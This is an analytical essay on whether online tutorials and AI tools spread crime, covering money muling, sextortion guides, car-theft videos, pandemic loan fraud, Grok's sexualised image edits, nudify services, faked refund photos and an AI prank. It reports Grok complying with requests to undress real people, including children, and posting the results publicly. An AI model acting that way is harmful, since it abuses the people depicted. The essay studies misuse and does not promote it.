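The share of people who clicked was eight times higher in the second campaign. But people also saw the advertisements about four times as often, so the click rate per viewing only doubled, from about 0.24% to 0.48%. Repetition therefore probably explains much of the difference. Mules have likewise told researchers that recruiters in their neighbourhoods ask several times before someone agrees. The rest of the difference may come from Instagram's software, which shows the advertisement to users who are likely to click.

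Men clicked significantly more often than women. The click rate was also high between midnight and six in the morning. Bekkers and colleagues take this as a sign that a small group was deliberately looking for ways to earn money. That is possible, but few people are online at those hours, so a few clicks can raise the rate a lot.

The assurance that others had done it drew the fewest clicks. If people learn crime from those around them, this may be because the "others" in the advertisement were strangers. The researchers suggest that real recruiters have followers who already know about muling, and perhaps have done it, while most people who saw the experiment's advertisements did not. The claim that muling was legal worked about as well as the promise of money, so some of those who clicked may have believed it, which would make them closer to a recruiter's victims than to willing offenders.

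A click also doesn't show that someone would have handed over a card. The experiment didn't collect information on why people clicked, and Instagram supplied only estimated numbers. *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, by Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues, reports a separate survey of young people in the Netherlands in which less than 1% admitted to having been a mule. Some thought it normal for recruiters to approach them, and many underestimated the consequences.

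Trust seems to matter more than advertising when someone is deciding whether to take part. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, surveyed 208 people, 99 of whom said they had moved money for others. In 80% of cases, the request had come from someone they knew, online or offline. The study included only people who had said in screening questions that they would be willing to move money, so the figure can't describe mules in general. Some of these acquaintances may have been recruiters who had befriended them online. Still, the finding is consistent with the Ghanaian accounts, in which newcomers almost always started through a person rather than a post.

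#### What surveys of the public show

Surveys suggest that many people come across fraud tips, but estimates vary widely. In Sift's *Q4 2025 Digital Trust Index* (2025), 22% of 1,075 American adults said they had seen online tutorials on getting refunds dishonestly, mostly on TikTok and Facebook. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Consumers Targeted by Social Media Fraud Ads* reports a figure of 58% among UK and US consumers from Netacea, which, like Sift, sells fraud protection. Netacea counted any refund trick that an influencer presented as ordinary content, which may include advice that others would not call a tutorial. Fortune (2024) reported earlier Sift data showing that 34% of Gen Z had seen offers to take part in online fraud.

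Sift also reports that 10% had tried refund tactics themselves, but its example is returning worn clothes, which people did long before TikTok, so this doesn't show that the tutorials taught them. A study that the University of Portsmouth (2026) helped to produce examined nearly 500,000 posts on cybercrime forums and Telegram. Most refund fraud offenders were males between 14 and 30, with an average age of 19, and many were students or unemployed, according to Credit Connect's *Refund fraud could be costing retailers over £5bn* (2026). The ages presumably come from what members disclosed, because forums rarely check ages.

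UK survey data show no lasting rise in admitted fraud, which suggests that these tips are not turning large numbers of ordinary people into fraudsters. Cifas' *Fraud Behaviours Survey 2025* asked 2,000 UK adults about first-party fraud, which means lying about oneself or giving false information for gain, such as claiming that a parcel never arrived. The share who admitted to it was 8% in 2021, 11% in 2023 and 8% again in 2025. Attitudes changed far more, with the share who thought money muling was "reasonable" rising from 5% to 21% over the same four years.

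The survey provides much less evidence about serious fraud. If tutorials and AI had produced 5,000 new romance fraudsters in the UK, that would be about one adult in 11,000, and a sample of 2,000 would probably not include any of them.

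## Sextortion guides: a test of whether tutorials cause crime

A survey of British adults would also miss new blackmailers, many of whom seem to work from West Africa. The best-known claim that tutorials cause serious crime therefore relies on victims' reports. It concerns financial sextortion, which some Yahoo Boys teach and which involves blackmailing people over sexual pictures. The victim is often a teenage boy, and the offender typically poses as a girl on social media and demands money as soon as the boy sends a picture.

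Paying rarely ends the blackmail, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. In its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC says it knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who killed themselves after becoming victims.

### The Network Contagion study

The claim comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies how harmful material spreads online. In *A Digital Pandemic*, Raffile, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024) attributed nearly all financial sextortion of minors to Yahoo Boys, and called a tenfold rise in cases over 18 months "a direct result" of the instructional videos and scripts they had shared on TikTok, YouTube and Scribd.

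The scripts had more than half a million views across the three platforms. One seller's TikTok videos had over 75,000 views before the researchers reported them and they were removed. Commenters, writing mostly in Nigerian Pidgin, asked for copies. After the researchers viewed this material once, TikTok began to recommend guides to other frauds.

Victims on a support forum often reported receiving the same threats word for word, and these matched the public scripts. Raffile and colleagues saw offenders use the scripts against minors in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands. The same material appears in the court files of a Nigerian man, one of five people US prosecutors charged over about $2.5 million in Bitcoin payments.

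The researchers knew of only three indictments for this kind of sextortion, so they relied mainly on online posts to attribute it to Yahoo Boys. Yahoo Boys usually work alone or in small groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nigerian 'Yahoo Boys' Behind Social Media Sextortion Surge in the US*. A public guide is more useful to people who work that way than to members of a large gang with its own trainers.

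### Did the guides cause the rise?

The most popular scripts came before the rise in victims' reports. They had been public since 2021, while the FBI's figure for the rise covers roughly the 18 months to October 2023. But Raffile and colleagues give total views without saying when people watched, so readers can't check whether viewing increased shortly before reports did. One of their examples, a set of four scripts on YouTube, dates from September 2022, when the rise was already under way.

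Offenders were also following a common routine long before Yahoo Boys posted one on TikTok. In *Online sextortion*, Edwards and Hollely (2023) analysed 23,705 reports that victims had sent to an anti-fraud forum since 2013. Offenders changed platforms over the decade, but their tactics were "remarkably standardised". They usually appeared as a young woman, moved the conversation to another service, most often Skype, and then demanded money. Some of the eWhoring tutorials had also suggested blackmail.

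The older reports don't reliably show when offenders began targeting teenage boys, because the forum refused to help anyone who had knowingly engaged in sexual talk with a minor, and this probably put off teenage victims too. The guides may have had their greatest effect on this shift to teenage boys, since the ones that Raffile and colleagues read directed offenders to schools and youth sports teams.

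The identical messages are the strongest evidence for the claim that guides cause sextortion. Strangers are unlikely to have written the same threats independently, so at least some offenders probably copied them. But they could have copied from a friend, and whoever posted a script on Scribd may have taken it from messages that had already worked on a victim. One group could also have sent many of the identical messages. Even offenders who copied a public guide might have blackmailed people in their own words without it.

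Half a million views could be enough to produce a crime wave. If 1% of the views came from people who went on to blackmail someone, and each of those 5,000 people had four victims who reported it, they would account for all of the about 20,000 financial sextortion reports that NCMEC had received by January 2024. The 1% is only an illustration and may be too high. Some views were repeats or came from people who were merely curious, and only about 1% of the young people who saw the Dutch money-mule advertisements even clicked on them.

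Nobody knows what the viewers would have done without the guides. Raffile and colleagues describe Yahoo Boys as established fraudsters who had moved from romance and job scams into sextortion. If a guide persuades a romance fraudster to blackmail teenagers instead, it creates a new sextortion offender but not a new fraudster. That is still terrible for the teenagers, but the guide has not turned a law-abiding person into an offender.

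Some of the rise must come from better reporting. US agencies had issued a national safety alert, and in early 2023 Snapchat added a separate reporting category for sextortion. Raffile and colleagues also cite a 7,200% increase in NCMEC's figures between 2021 and 2022, but NCMEC began tracking the trend only in 2022, so the 2021 figure is a weak baseline.

Better reporting probably can't explain all of the tenfold rise, though. Australian authorities estimated in 2023 that 1 in 10 victims went to the police. If that was also true in the United States, the share of victims who reported would have had to start at about 1% for reporting alone to explain the rise.

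The study's survey figures are less convincing. In a 2018 US survey, 5% of teenagers said they had been victims of sextortion. In a 2023 survey by Snapchat's parent company, 51% of young people said it had happened to them or their friends. If each person has an independent 5% risk, there is a 43% chance that someone with ten friends is a victim or has a friend who is. A small increase in the crime could therefore be enough to explain the difference between the two results.

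The guides very probably helped some offenders and may have steered others towards targeting children. The evidence doesn't show that the guides caused most of the tenfold rise.

### Reports since the study

Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC have continued to increase, from more than 36,000 in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2025, or about 137 a day in 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025) gives figures for the first half of each year, which can be subtracted from the annual totals to estimate the second half.

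| Period | Reports of financial sextortion |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 13,842 |
| July–December 2024 | About 22,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 23,593 |
| July–December 2025 | About 26,000 |

Most of the increase came between the first and second halves of 2024. That May, the REPORT Act began requiring US online platforms to report the online enticement of children, the category that includes financial sextortion. The new legal duty is a simpler explanation for such a sudden jump than a burst of new tutorials. The second-half figures are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting first-half figures that NCMEC may have revised later.

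The same law had an even larger effect on reports of child sex trafficking. Platforms sent 8,480 in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes to the law. Reports of financial sextortion kept rising after the jump, but much more slowly. They could still be missing a growing share of cases, because NCMEC says offenders are moving conversations more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing.

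The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025 and referred over 5,700 of them to NCMEC, according to CyberScoop (2026). In 2023, Australian police were receiving about 300 complaints a month and a Canadian reporting centre about 50 a week, according to figures that Raffile and colleagues cite.

Investigators can't find out where an offender learned the crime until they identify the offender. In June 2026, four Tennessee state agents were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims, according to the state's investigation bureau (TBI, 2026). Agents still looking for victims are unlikely to have time to trace how each blackmailer learned the method.

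### AI-made images in sextortion

With AI, an offender doesn't need to persuade the victim to send a picture. The offender can take an ordinary photograph from social media, turn it into a fake nude with a nudify app, and threaten to publish the result. In October 2022, a Houston crime hotline received at least eight reports from mothers whose teenage sons had been threatened with such images. Offenders also use AI to pose more convincingly as girls.

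Snapchat reports that 31% of the teenagers approached by sextortion offenders had shared a compromising picture. Offenders who use a nudify app could also threaten the other 69% with fake pictures, roughly tripling the number of possible victims. A fake is probably a weaker threat than a real picture, but a frightened 14-year-old may not expect his classmates to tell the difference.

No one has published a count of how often this happens. Raffile and colleagues said offenders were using AI in only a fraction of cases in early 2024. According to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025), NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that offenders were blackmailing children much faster, but offenders with a good script can also work quickly without AI.

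NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved generative AI and child exploitation, but most were not about sextortion. Over 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had searched its AI training data for abuse images. Those reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. About 182,000 others involved people who possessed AI-made abuse images, or made or tried to make them. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these people were blackmailing someone for money.

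AI will also make the guides harder to trace. Identical messages were the best sign that offenders were copying from a common source, but a chatbot can reword the script for each victim.

### Stolen cars: a clearer test

Two crime waves that didn't depend on AI help separate the effect of instructions from other causes. Most Kia and Hyundai cars from the 2011 to 2021 model years lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. In 2021, teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars using a simple technique, and in June 2022 the videos became popular across the country.

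*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) used monthly theft records from 60 large US cities between January 2021 and August 2023. The technique worked only on certain cars, so thefts of other makes could show what would have happened without the videos. If the police had become less effective, or more people had needed money, thefts of all makes should have risen.

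Before June 2022, Kia and Hyundai thefts followed a similar trend to thefts of other makes. Over the next 15 months, they rose about 650% relative to other makes, from roughly 10 a month in the average city to 75. The gap opened in the month the videos spread and kept growing for about eight months. Rollins estimates 64,000 additional thefts. Google searches for the videos jumped about a month before searches for the thefts did, so people were not just looking for the videos after hearing about the thefts.

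Rollins also tested whether places with more exposure had more thefts, using an index of Facebook friendships to measure each city's connection to Milwaukee. In the more closely connected cities, the increase in Kia and Hyundai thefts was about 55% larger. The difference remained large when he controlled for poverty, population, earlier crime rates and several other factors one at a time, although some estimates became less precise.

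The study also has evidence on whether offenders had simply switched from other targets or crimes, which the sextortion data leave open. Thefts of other makes rose by about 20% in the closely connected cities relative to the others, so thieves were not just choosing different cars. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, total vehicle thefts rose 22% more in the better-connected places and arrests for vehicle theft rose 16% more, while burglary, violent crime and drug offences hardly changed. If existing criminals had given up burglary to steal cars, burglary should have fallen.

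Arrests rose mainly among minors and people aged 18 to 25, with no clear effect among those aged 31 to 35. Criminologists warn that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to be caught, which can exaggerate their share of the thefts (Fortune, 2023). Rollins's comparison reduces this problem, because teenagers are probably about as easy to catch in cities with few ties to Milwaukee as in cities with many.

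This is a working paper, and its arrest figures vary a lot from month to month. But together, the timing, the unaffected makes and the links to Milwaukee are strong evidence that online instruction led to more thefts.

The videos taught the technique and also showed young people that stealing a car could win them an audience, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Rollins thinks attention was the main motive, partly because the thefts didn't lead to more crime of other kinds. Readers of a sextortion guide hope to make money, and they have to deceive a stranger and collect a payment, which takes more persistence than a joyride. The size of the car-theft effect therefore doesn't show how large any effect on sextortion would be.

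#### Los Angeles and the danger of a simple before-and-after count

Rollins left out Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee because Kia and Hyundai thefts had risen there before June 2022, probably as knowledge of the weakness spread among local thieves. In Los Angeles, a simple before-and-after comparison could be very misleading. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) examined 521,098 thefts there from 2000 to 2022. Kias rose from 1.5% of stolen vehicles in 2015–2019 to 9.5% in 2021–2022, and Hyundais from 1.6% to 7.7%.

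These figures don't show that the videos caused the whole change. Of the 24 months in the later period, 17 came before the videos were popular, and vehicle theft in the city had been climbing steeply since August 2019. Jobanputra and colleagues make no causal claim. The sextortion study relies on the same kind of before-and-after comparison, but it has no comparison group like the other makes of car.

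Hyundai and Kia later offered owners a software update that made the technique harder to use. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than similar cars without the update, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2025), which studies insurance claims. Vandalism claims for the updated cars went up, possibly because of failed thefts. If so, would-be thieves were still trying the technique on cars where it no longer worked, and the instructions had added crime only when the car was easy to steal.

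### Pandemic loans and copied applications

The second comparison, fraud against the Paycheck Protection Program, is closer to sextortion because it involved money and people passed instructions to others they knew. The program lent US businesses $793 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic, and borrowers who met the conditions didn't have to repay. It began in April 2020, so nobody had experience defrauding it before then.

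Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used public records of about 11.5 million of these loans. They flagged a loan as suspicious if, for example, the company wasn't properly registered, several loans went to one home address, or the borrower had reported far more employees to another relief programme. About 12% of loans in the average postal area had at least one flag. A flag isn't proof of fraud, but several separate indicators gave similar results.

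They then used Facebook friendships to test whether fraud spread through social ties. Areas whose residents had many friends in high-fraud places had far more suspicious loans. Physical distance didn't matter once the researchers accounted for friendships, and the link was similar when they counted only friendships with places at least 500 miles away. A local advertising campaign or a dishonest local accountant can't easily explain a link over that distance.

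Friends tend to resemble each other, so connected areas might have had similar fraud rates even if nobody learned from anyone else. Griffin and colleagues measured how alike areas were in income, education, race and other characteristics. This similarity predicted fraud by itself, but not after they included friendships. Among areas with identical fraud rates in the programme's first round, fraud then grew much faster in those with strong ties to high-fraud places.

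They found 136 public social media groups that discussed pandemic relief and matched more than 17,600 members to loans by name. Members of groups that used words suggesting instructions, such as "method" and "sauce", had substantially more suspicious loans than members of more innocent groups. This finding is weaker than the one about friendships, because people who joined such groups may already have been more willing to cheat.

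Like the identical threats, some loan applications looked as if they had been copied from one template. Griffin and colleagues found clusters of loans in the same county with the same lender, industry, amount and number of employees. These clusters were more common in counties with social ties to each other. Borrowers also tended to use whichever online lender was popular among their connections, but social ties didn't predict who used the two largest traditional banks, where suspicious loans were rare.

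This is stronger evidence than the identical sextortion messages. Raffile and colleagues found matching text, while Griffin and colleagues found matching details and showed that they were more common where people had the right connections. But besides instructions, friends can pass on the belief that everyone is doing it or the name of someone who will fill in the form for a fee. In a related loan programme, some agents seemed to specialise in suspicious applications. Griffin and colleagues' study therefore shows that fraud spread between people who knew each other, but it doesn't isolate the effect of written instructions.

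### Evidence that would settle the question

The car and loan studies suggest a proper test of the sextortion claim. Researchers would first need records of when and where people viewed each guide, which TikTok, YouTube and Scribd should have. If guides lead to more offences, sextortion from a region should rise soon after its residents start viewing them, and rise most where they view them most.

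A good test also needs a comparison group, like the other makes of car. Messaging platforms could count blackmail messages that match a public script and those that don't. A new reporting law or awareness campaign should affect both about equally. If matching messages increased while the others stayed level, the guide would probably have added offences. If the others fell by as much as matching messages rose, existing blackmailers would just have changed their wording. The method would work best on messages from before offenders commonly used chatbots to rewrite their scripts.

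Researchers would then have to check whether offenders had switched from other frauds, ideally by following the same accounts. An account used for romance scams for two years before its owner found a sextortion guide would be evidence that the owner had switched methods. Many new accounts would be only weak evidence of new offenders, because banned users open new accounts.

Researchers could measure harm without relying on reports by giving teenagers the same survey every year and asking only about their own experiences. *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, an analysis of reports to NCMEC, says that 3.5% to 5% of people are believed to have experienced some form of sextortion before adulthood. The demands reported in earlier surveys were mostly sexual or relational, so a new survey would have to ask separately about money.

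Platforms could also remove particular guides on different dates in different countries and check whether matching messages declined first where the guides were removed first. TikTok's removal of the seller's videos was a chance to do this on a small scale, but no one published a measurement of the effect.

Seized phones could show what an individual offender learned and when. If a man searched for a guide, saved a script and contacted his first victim in the same week, with no sign of earlier fraud, the guide probably played a large part. If he had been defrauding people for years before a friend sent him the script, the script probably didn't make him an offender. Police in Nigeria and the United States already collect this kind of evidence for prosecutions. A study of even 50 phones would be better evidence of whether guides create offenders than another count of views.

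## Misuse that needs only one instruction: fake nudes, false refund photos and pranks

Some misuse of AI takes almost no work, because a tool does nearly all of it. People can learn it from a single example, by seeing a picture and the request that produced it, then repeating the request with someone else's photograph. Sextortion takes much more work even with a guide, from setting up a false account to collecting money from a frightened stranger.

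### How the Grok wave spread

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and posting a fake nude of a real person used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph of the person, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to the X account of its chatbot, Grok, and one public reply could now do all four. A user replied to someone's post, mentioned Grok and described the change. Grok took the photograph from the post and published the altered version in the same thread, where the person in it could see it.

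Anyone reading the thread saw the wording of the request next to its result, so they could learn the method for free and see that it worked. People who sell courses often have to fake that proof. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 image requests to Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that simple, direct requests were enough.

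People seem to have copied one another's wording. *Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, examined more than 1,600 requests that users posted in one hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical. The analysts searched by keyword, which favours stock phrases, so the true share of repeated language was probably lower. Some of the repetition came from a few very active accounts pasting the same words under many photographs.

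The Quint, an Indian news site, dates the rise to 27 December, when one user was posting such requests under several people's pictures. By 30 December there were hundreds. On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before. Requests were already growing, so Musk's post can't account for the whole increase, but it showed a huge audience what the tool would do.

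Four groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues report the figures from one of them, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Fortune (2026) published another estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 images | 53% |
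| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women, based on 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, based on 20,000 images | About 65%, or 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |

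The totals are closer when compared by the hour, since 1.8 million images works out to about 8,300 an hour and 3 million to about 11,400. Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and treated swimwear as sexualised. All of these are counts of images, and nobody has published a count of the people in them.

The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance could shift that estimate by about a fifth in either direction, but it would still be above 18,000.

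### What happened after the restrictions

Around 9 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change, so the volume would have fallen by 78% if they had carried on as before and nobody new had subscribed. Paying is a small step, but the requirement excluded most of the people who had been taking part, and subscribing also meant giving X their billing details.

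On 14 January, X announced a second set of limits, this time on undressing pictures of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, so most of the fall came before the announcement or on the day of it. X may have changed the system before announcing it, subscribers may have asked for different things, or the novelty may have been wearing off. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the effect of the restrictions from waning interest.

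The restrictions also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in somewhat less revealing outfits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which people could still use without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In February, Reuters journalists were still getting non-consensual sexualised images of people, as OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

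Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of what remained on X itself. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images that a user had explicitly requested. One researcher, working alone to spare colleagues the material, checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

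The figures of 65% of images and 3% are not comparable, so they don't show that the problem shrank. The January estimates counted how people looked in the pictures, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which Grok had met an explicit request, and they have no data from before the restrictions. Another 1,436 conversations had lost their images by the time of the analysis, and if X had deleted some of those for breaking its rules, the true rate was higher. The data do show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, mostly at a few per cent of image conversations a day and once at just over 6%.

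The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 who did it more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active made about a fifth, or roughly 34 images each. The craze may have faded, with most imitators gone and a few committed abusers left. But CIR had found very active accounts in January too, so the pattern may not be new.

### Investigations and new laws

Officials reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and the UK regulator Ofcom began an investigation the same day. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

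Investigations have taken much longer to reach conclusions. In early December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still described the Commission's decision as pending. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The steepest part of the wave lasted about nine days, too short for any investigation to finish, though the threat of one may have hurried X's restrictions.

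Individual users faced less risk of punishment. Musk said on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. CIR found at least partial location data for 16 of the 20 most active accounts it identified, in countries that included Argentina, Egypt, India, Spain and the UK. Sharing many of these images was already a crime in the UK, but police there could do little about an account in another country. In January the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the makers of such images for $150,000, according to Indicator, the publication run by Silverman and Mantzarlis, but victims would first have to identify the makers.

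### Nudify sites and apps

Nudify services produce a similar result with a few more steps. A user finds a site, uploads a photograph and receives a fake nude in private. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten such sites and found that they share broadly the same business model, in which the first few images are free and the user then has to buy credits.

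Nudify services take so little skill to use that tutorials for them have become lists of recommendations. Offlimits found that a Google search immediately brought up "overview" sites that discuss and promote these services. Some services also give a commission or free credits to people who refer new users. Promoters can therefore earn commission, much as some instructors do, without writing a lesson.

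Advertising reaches people who were not searching for nudifiers. Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for them in 2026 up to early September, or about 45 a day (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). Many came from repeat offenders whom Meta could easily have detected. Advertisers would be unlikely to keep returning unless the ads brought in paying customers.

The audience is large, though its size depends on what people count:

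- Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator. One had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average for the preceding winter and spring.
- A different list of ten had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over 6 million of them from the EU, according to research that NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes.
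- People had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times worldwide by 2026, according to Euronews (2026). One person may download several apps and never use them to make a picture.

The first two figures suggest that the audience almost quadrupled, but the lists may not contain the same sites. Mantzarlis and a colleague estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025) that the whole trade may bring in up to $36 million a year.

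Removals have had little visible effect so far. The largest forum for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, shut down in 2025, but traffic to nudify sites was higher that autumn. The forum mainly displayed finished videos, while nudify sites make new pictures. Indicator reported that a South Korean government audit found 85% of the deepfake pornography sites the country had banned were still reachable from there. A study of three forums where people made such images, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that new US regulation did not suppress activity.

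An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That afternoon, nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU, and the one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law. It is too soon to judge the ban from one afternoon. The ban will be harder to enforce against sites run from outside the EU, which may be why the Commission also sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta, the companies through which many users find these services.

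The technology behind a site also remains available after the site closes. AI Forensics audited tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found that only 3% of the tools it checked moderated their own output, The Next Web reported. Someone who moves there from a closed nudify site has to learn more than the site required, but much less than someone training a model.

### Damaged goods that were never damaged

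Online shops often accept a photograph as proof that goods arrived damaged, because taking back a cheap item costs more than it is worth. Dishonest buyers no longer need a damaged item to photograph, since an image generator can add a crack or a patch of mould to a picture of an intact one.

Chinese sellers complained of such claims around the Singles' Day sales in November 2025. WIRED reported on a woman who sold live crabs and received videos from a buyer in which most of them appeared dead. She noticed that the number of male and female crabs changed from one video to the next. Police concluded that the buyer had fabricated the videos and detained the buyer for eight days.

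The problem extends beyond China. Forter, a company that sells fraud detection, estimated at the end of 2025 that the use of AI-altered images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of the year. This is weak evidence, because Forter profits from concern about refund fraud and a percentage rise means little without the starting number. Shops also know only about the fakes they catch. The crab buyer made an obvious mistake, but someone who asked for a refund on one cracked mug with a fake photo would probably have gone unnoticed.

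Refund fraud skips the steps that gave other beginners the most trouble. The offender doesn't need to find a victim, build trust or launder money, because the shop returns the payment to the account it came from. But the shop also has the buyer's name and address, which made the buyer in the crab case easy to trace. A romance scammer, by contrast, can hide behind an invented person. Nothing has clearly ended this fraud, and if shops stopped accepting photographs, honest customers would have to return broken goods.

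### The "homeless man" prank

In October 2025, a prank spread on TikTok in which people used AI to add a dishevelled stranger to a photo of their home. They sent the picture to a parent or partner, said they had let a homeless man in, and posted the panicked replies. The videos explained the method, and the replies gave viewers a reason to copy it.

Some people who received the pictures called the police. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, and several other places in the United States and the UK warned people to stop, because officers were responding to what looked like real break-ins. An Ohio sheriff's office charged two minors. Nobody has published a total for the videos or the police calls, so the peak is known only from the cluster of warnings that month.

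The craze seems to have faded within weeks. The charges may have put some people off, but the prank also depended on the recipient not having heard of it, so each popular video and police warning made parents more likely to laugh or ask for a second picture. Fake nudes don't lose their effect this way, because they can hurt the person in them even when everyone knows they are fake.

### Do fewer steps mean faster spread?

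The Grok wave is good evidence that they do. Daily output rose fourteenfold within days, whereas Kia and Hyundai thefts kept climbing for about eight months after the videos became popular. But car thieves had to leave the house, find the right model and risk arrest, so the number of steps was not the only difference.

A fairer comparison is between Grok and the nudify sites, whose users want much the same thing. Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, against Grok's 6,700. But those figures cover only publicly posted pictures, and most users of nudify services keep theirs or share them privately. The ten leading nudify sites' 10 million visits a month come to more than 13,000 an hour. If half of those visits had produced one picture each, the sites would already have been making as many as Grok did when Oh counted.

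So Grok may not have increased the number of fake nudes nearly as much as the public figures suggest. The speed was clearly new. Nudify apps first became popular in 2017 and took years to reach an audience of that size, while Grok produced images at a comparable rate about a week after the first requests drew attention. Both require very little skill, but unlike the apps, Grok was free, already had the victim's photograph, and published every result beside its instructions.

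Visibility may therefore matter as much as the number of steps. The table compares the four kinds of misuse on this and other points.

| Misuse | Who sees the result | What the user gains | Main risk to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images on X | Anyone reading the thread, often including the victim | Sexual interest, attention, or the pleasure of humiliating someone | Losing the account; prosecution in some countries |
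| Nudify services | The user, and anyone the user sends the picture to | Sexual interest, or power over someone the user knows | Prosecution, if the victim finds out who made the picture |
| Refund photos | One employee or an automated system at the shop | The price of the goods | The shop has the buyer's name and address |
| "Homeless man" prank | The recipient, then everyone who watches the video | Attention and laughs | Charges for causing a false emergency call |

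Faking a refund photo takes about as few steps as the prank, but successful claims are private, so new offenders learn the trick only if someone boasts about it or teaches it. Refund fraud should therefore spread more slowly than the prank and last longer, but there are no counts of either to test this.

Differences in motive also limit the comparison. Many people will try a joke that is free and takes a minute, and most of the people Fontana and colleagues identified had only one case each. Few of them would have followed a long fraud script for money. A tool with fewer steps can therefore reach people who don't want to commit a crime and don't think they are committing one, which was probably true of some of the pranksters until the police arrived.

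## How a method spreads, wears out and can be forecast

A method with few steps can spread quickly, but it may stay small or stop making money within weeks. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) argues that online criminals face much the same problems as the founders of small technology companies. It divides the growth of a crime into six stages and suggests that this may help predict which new crimes will succeed.

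### Six stages of growth

The researchers add on Light Blue Touchpaper that criminals, unlike ordinary founders, have no outside investors. They have to pay for new products out of their profits, and so are running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The table applies the six stages to eWhoring.

| Stage | What it covers | In eWhoring |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Circumstances that make the crime possible | Strangers who will pay for sexual images online; pictures that are easy to copy |
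| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer needs before starting | A set of images, several accounts and knowledge of the trick |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first few victims | Holding more chats at once; selling images and lessons to other offenders |
| Bottlenecks | What slows that growth | Closed accounts, hours of typing, gift cards that lose value on exchange |
| Weak defence | Why nobody stops it | Embarrassed buyers who don't report; dating sites that don't bear the loss |
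| Saturation | What finally limits it | Overused pictures, crowded chatrooms and warier buyers |

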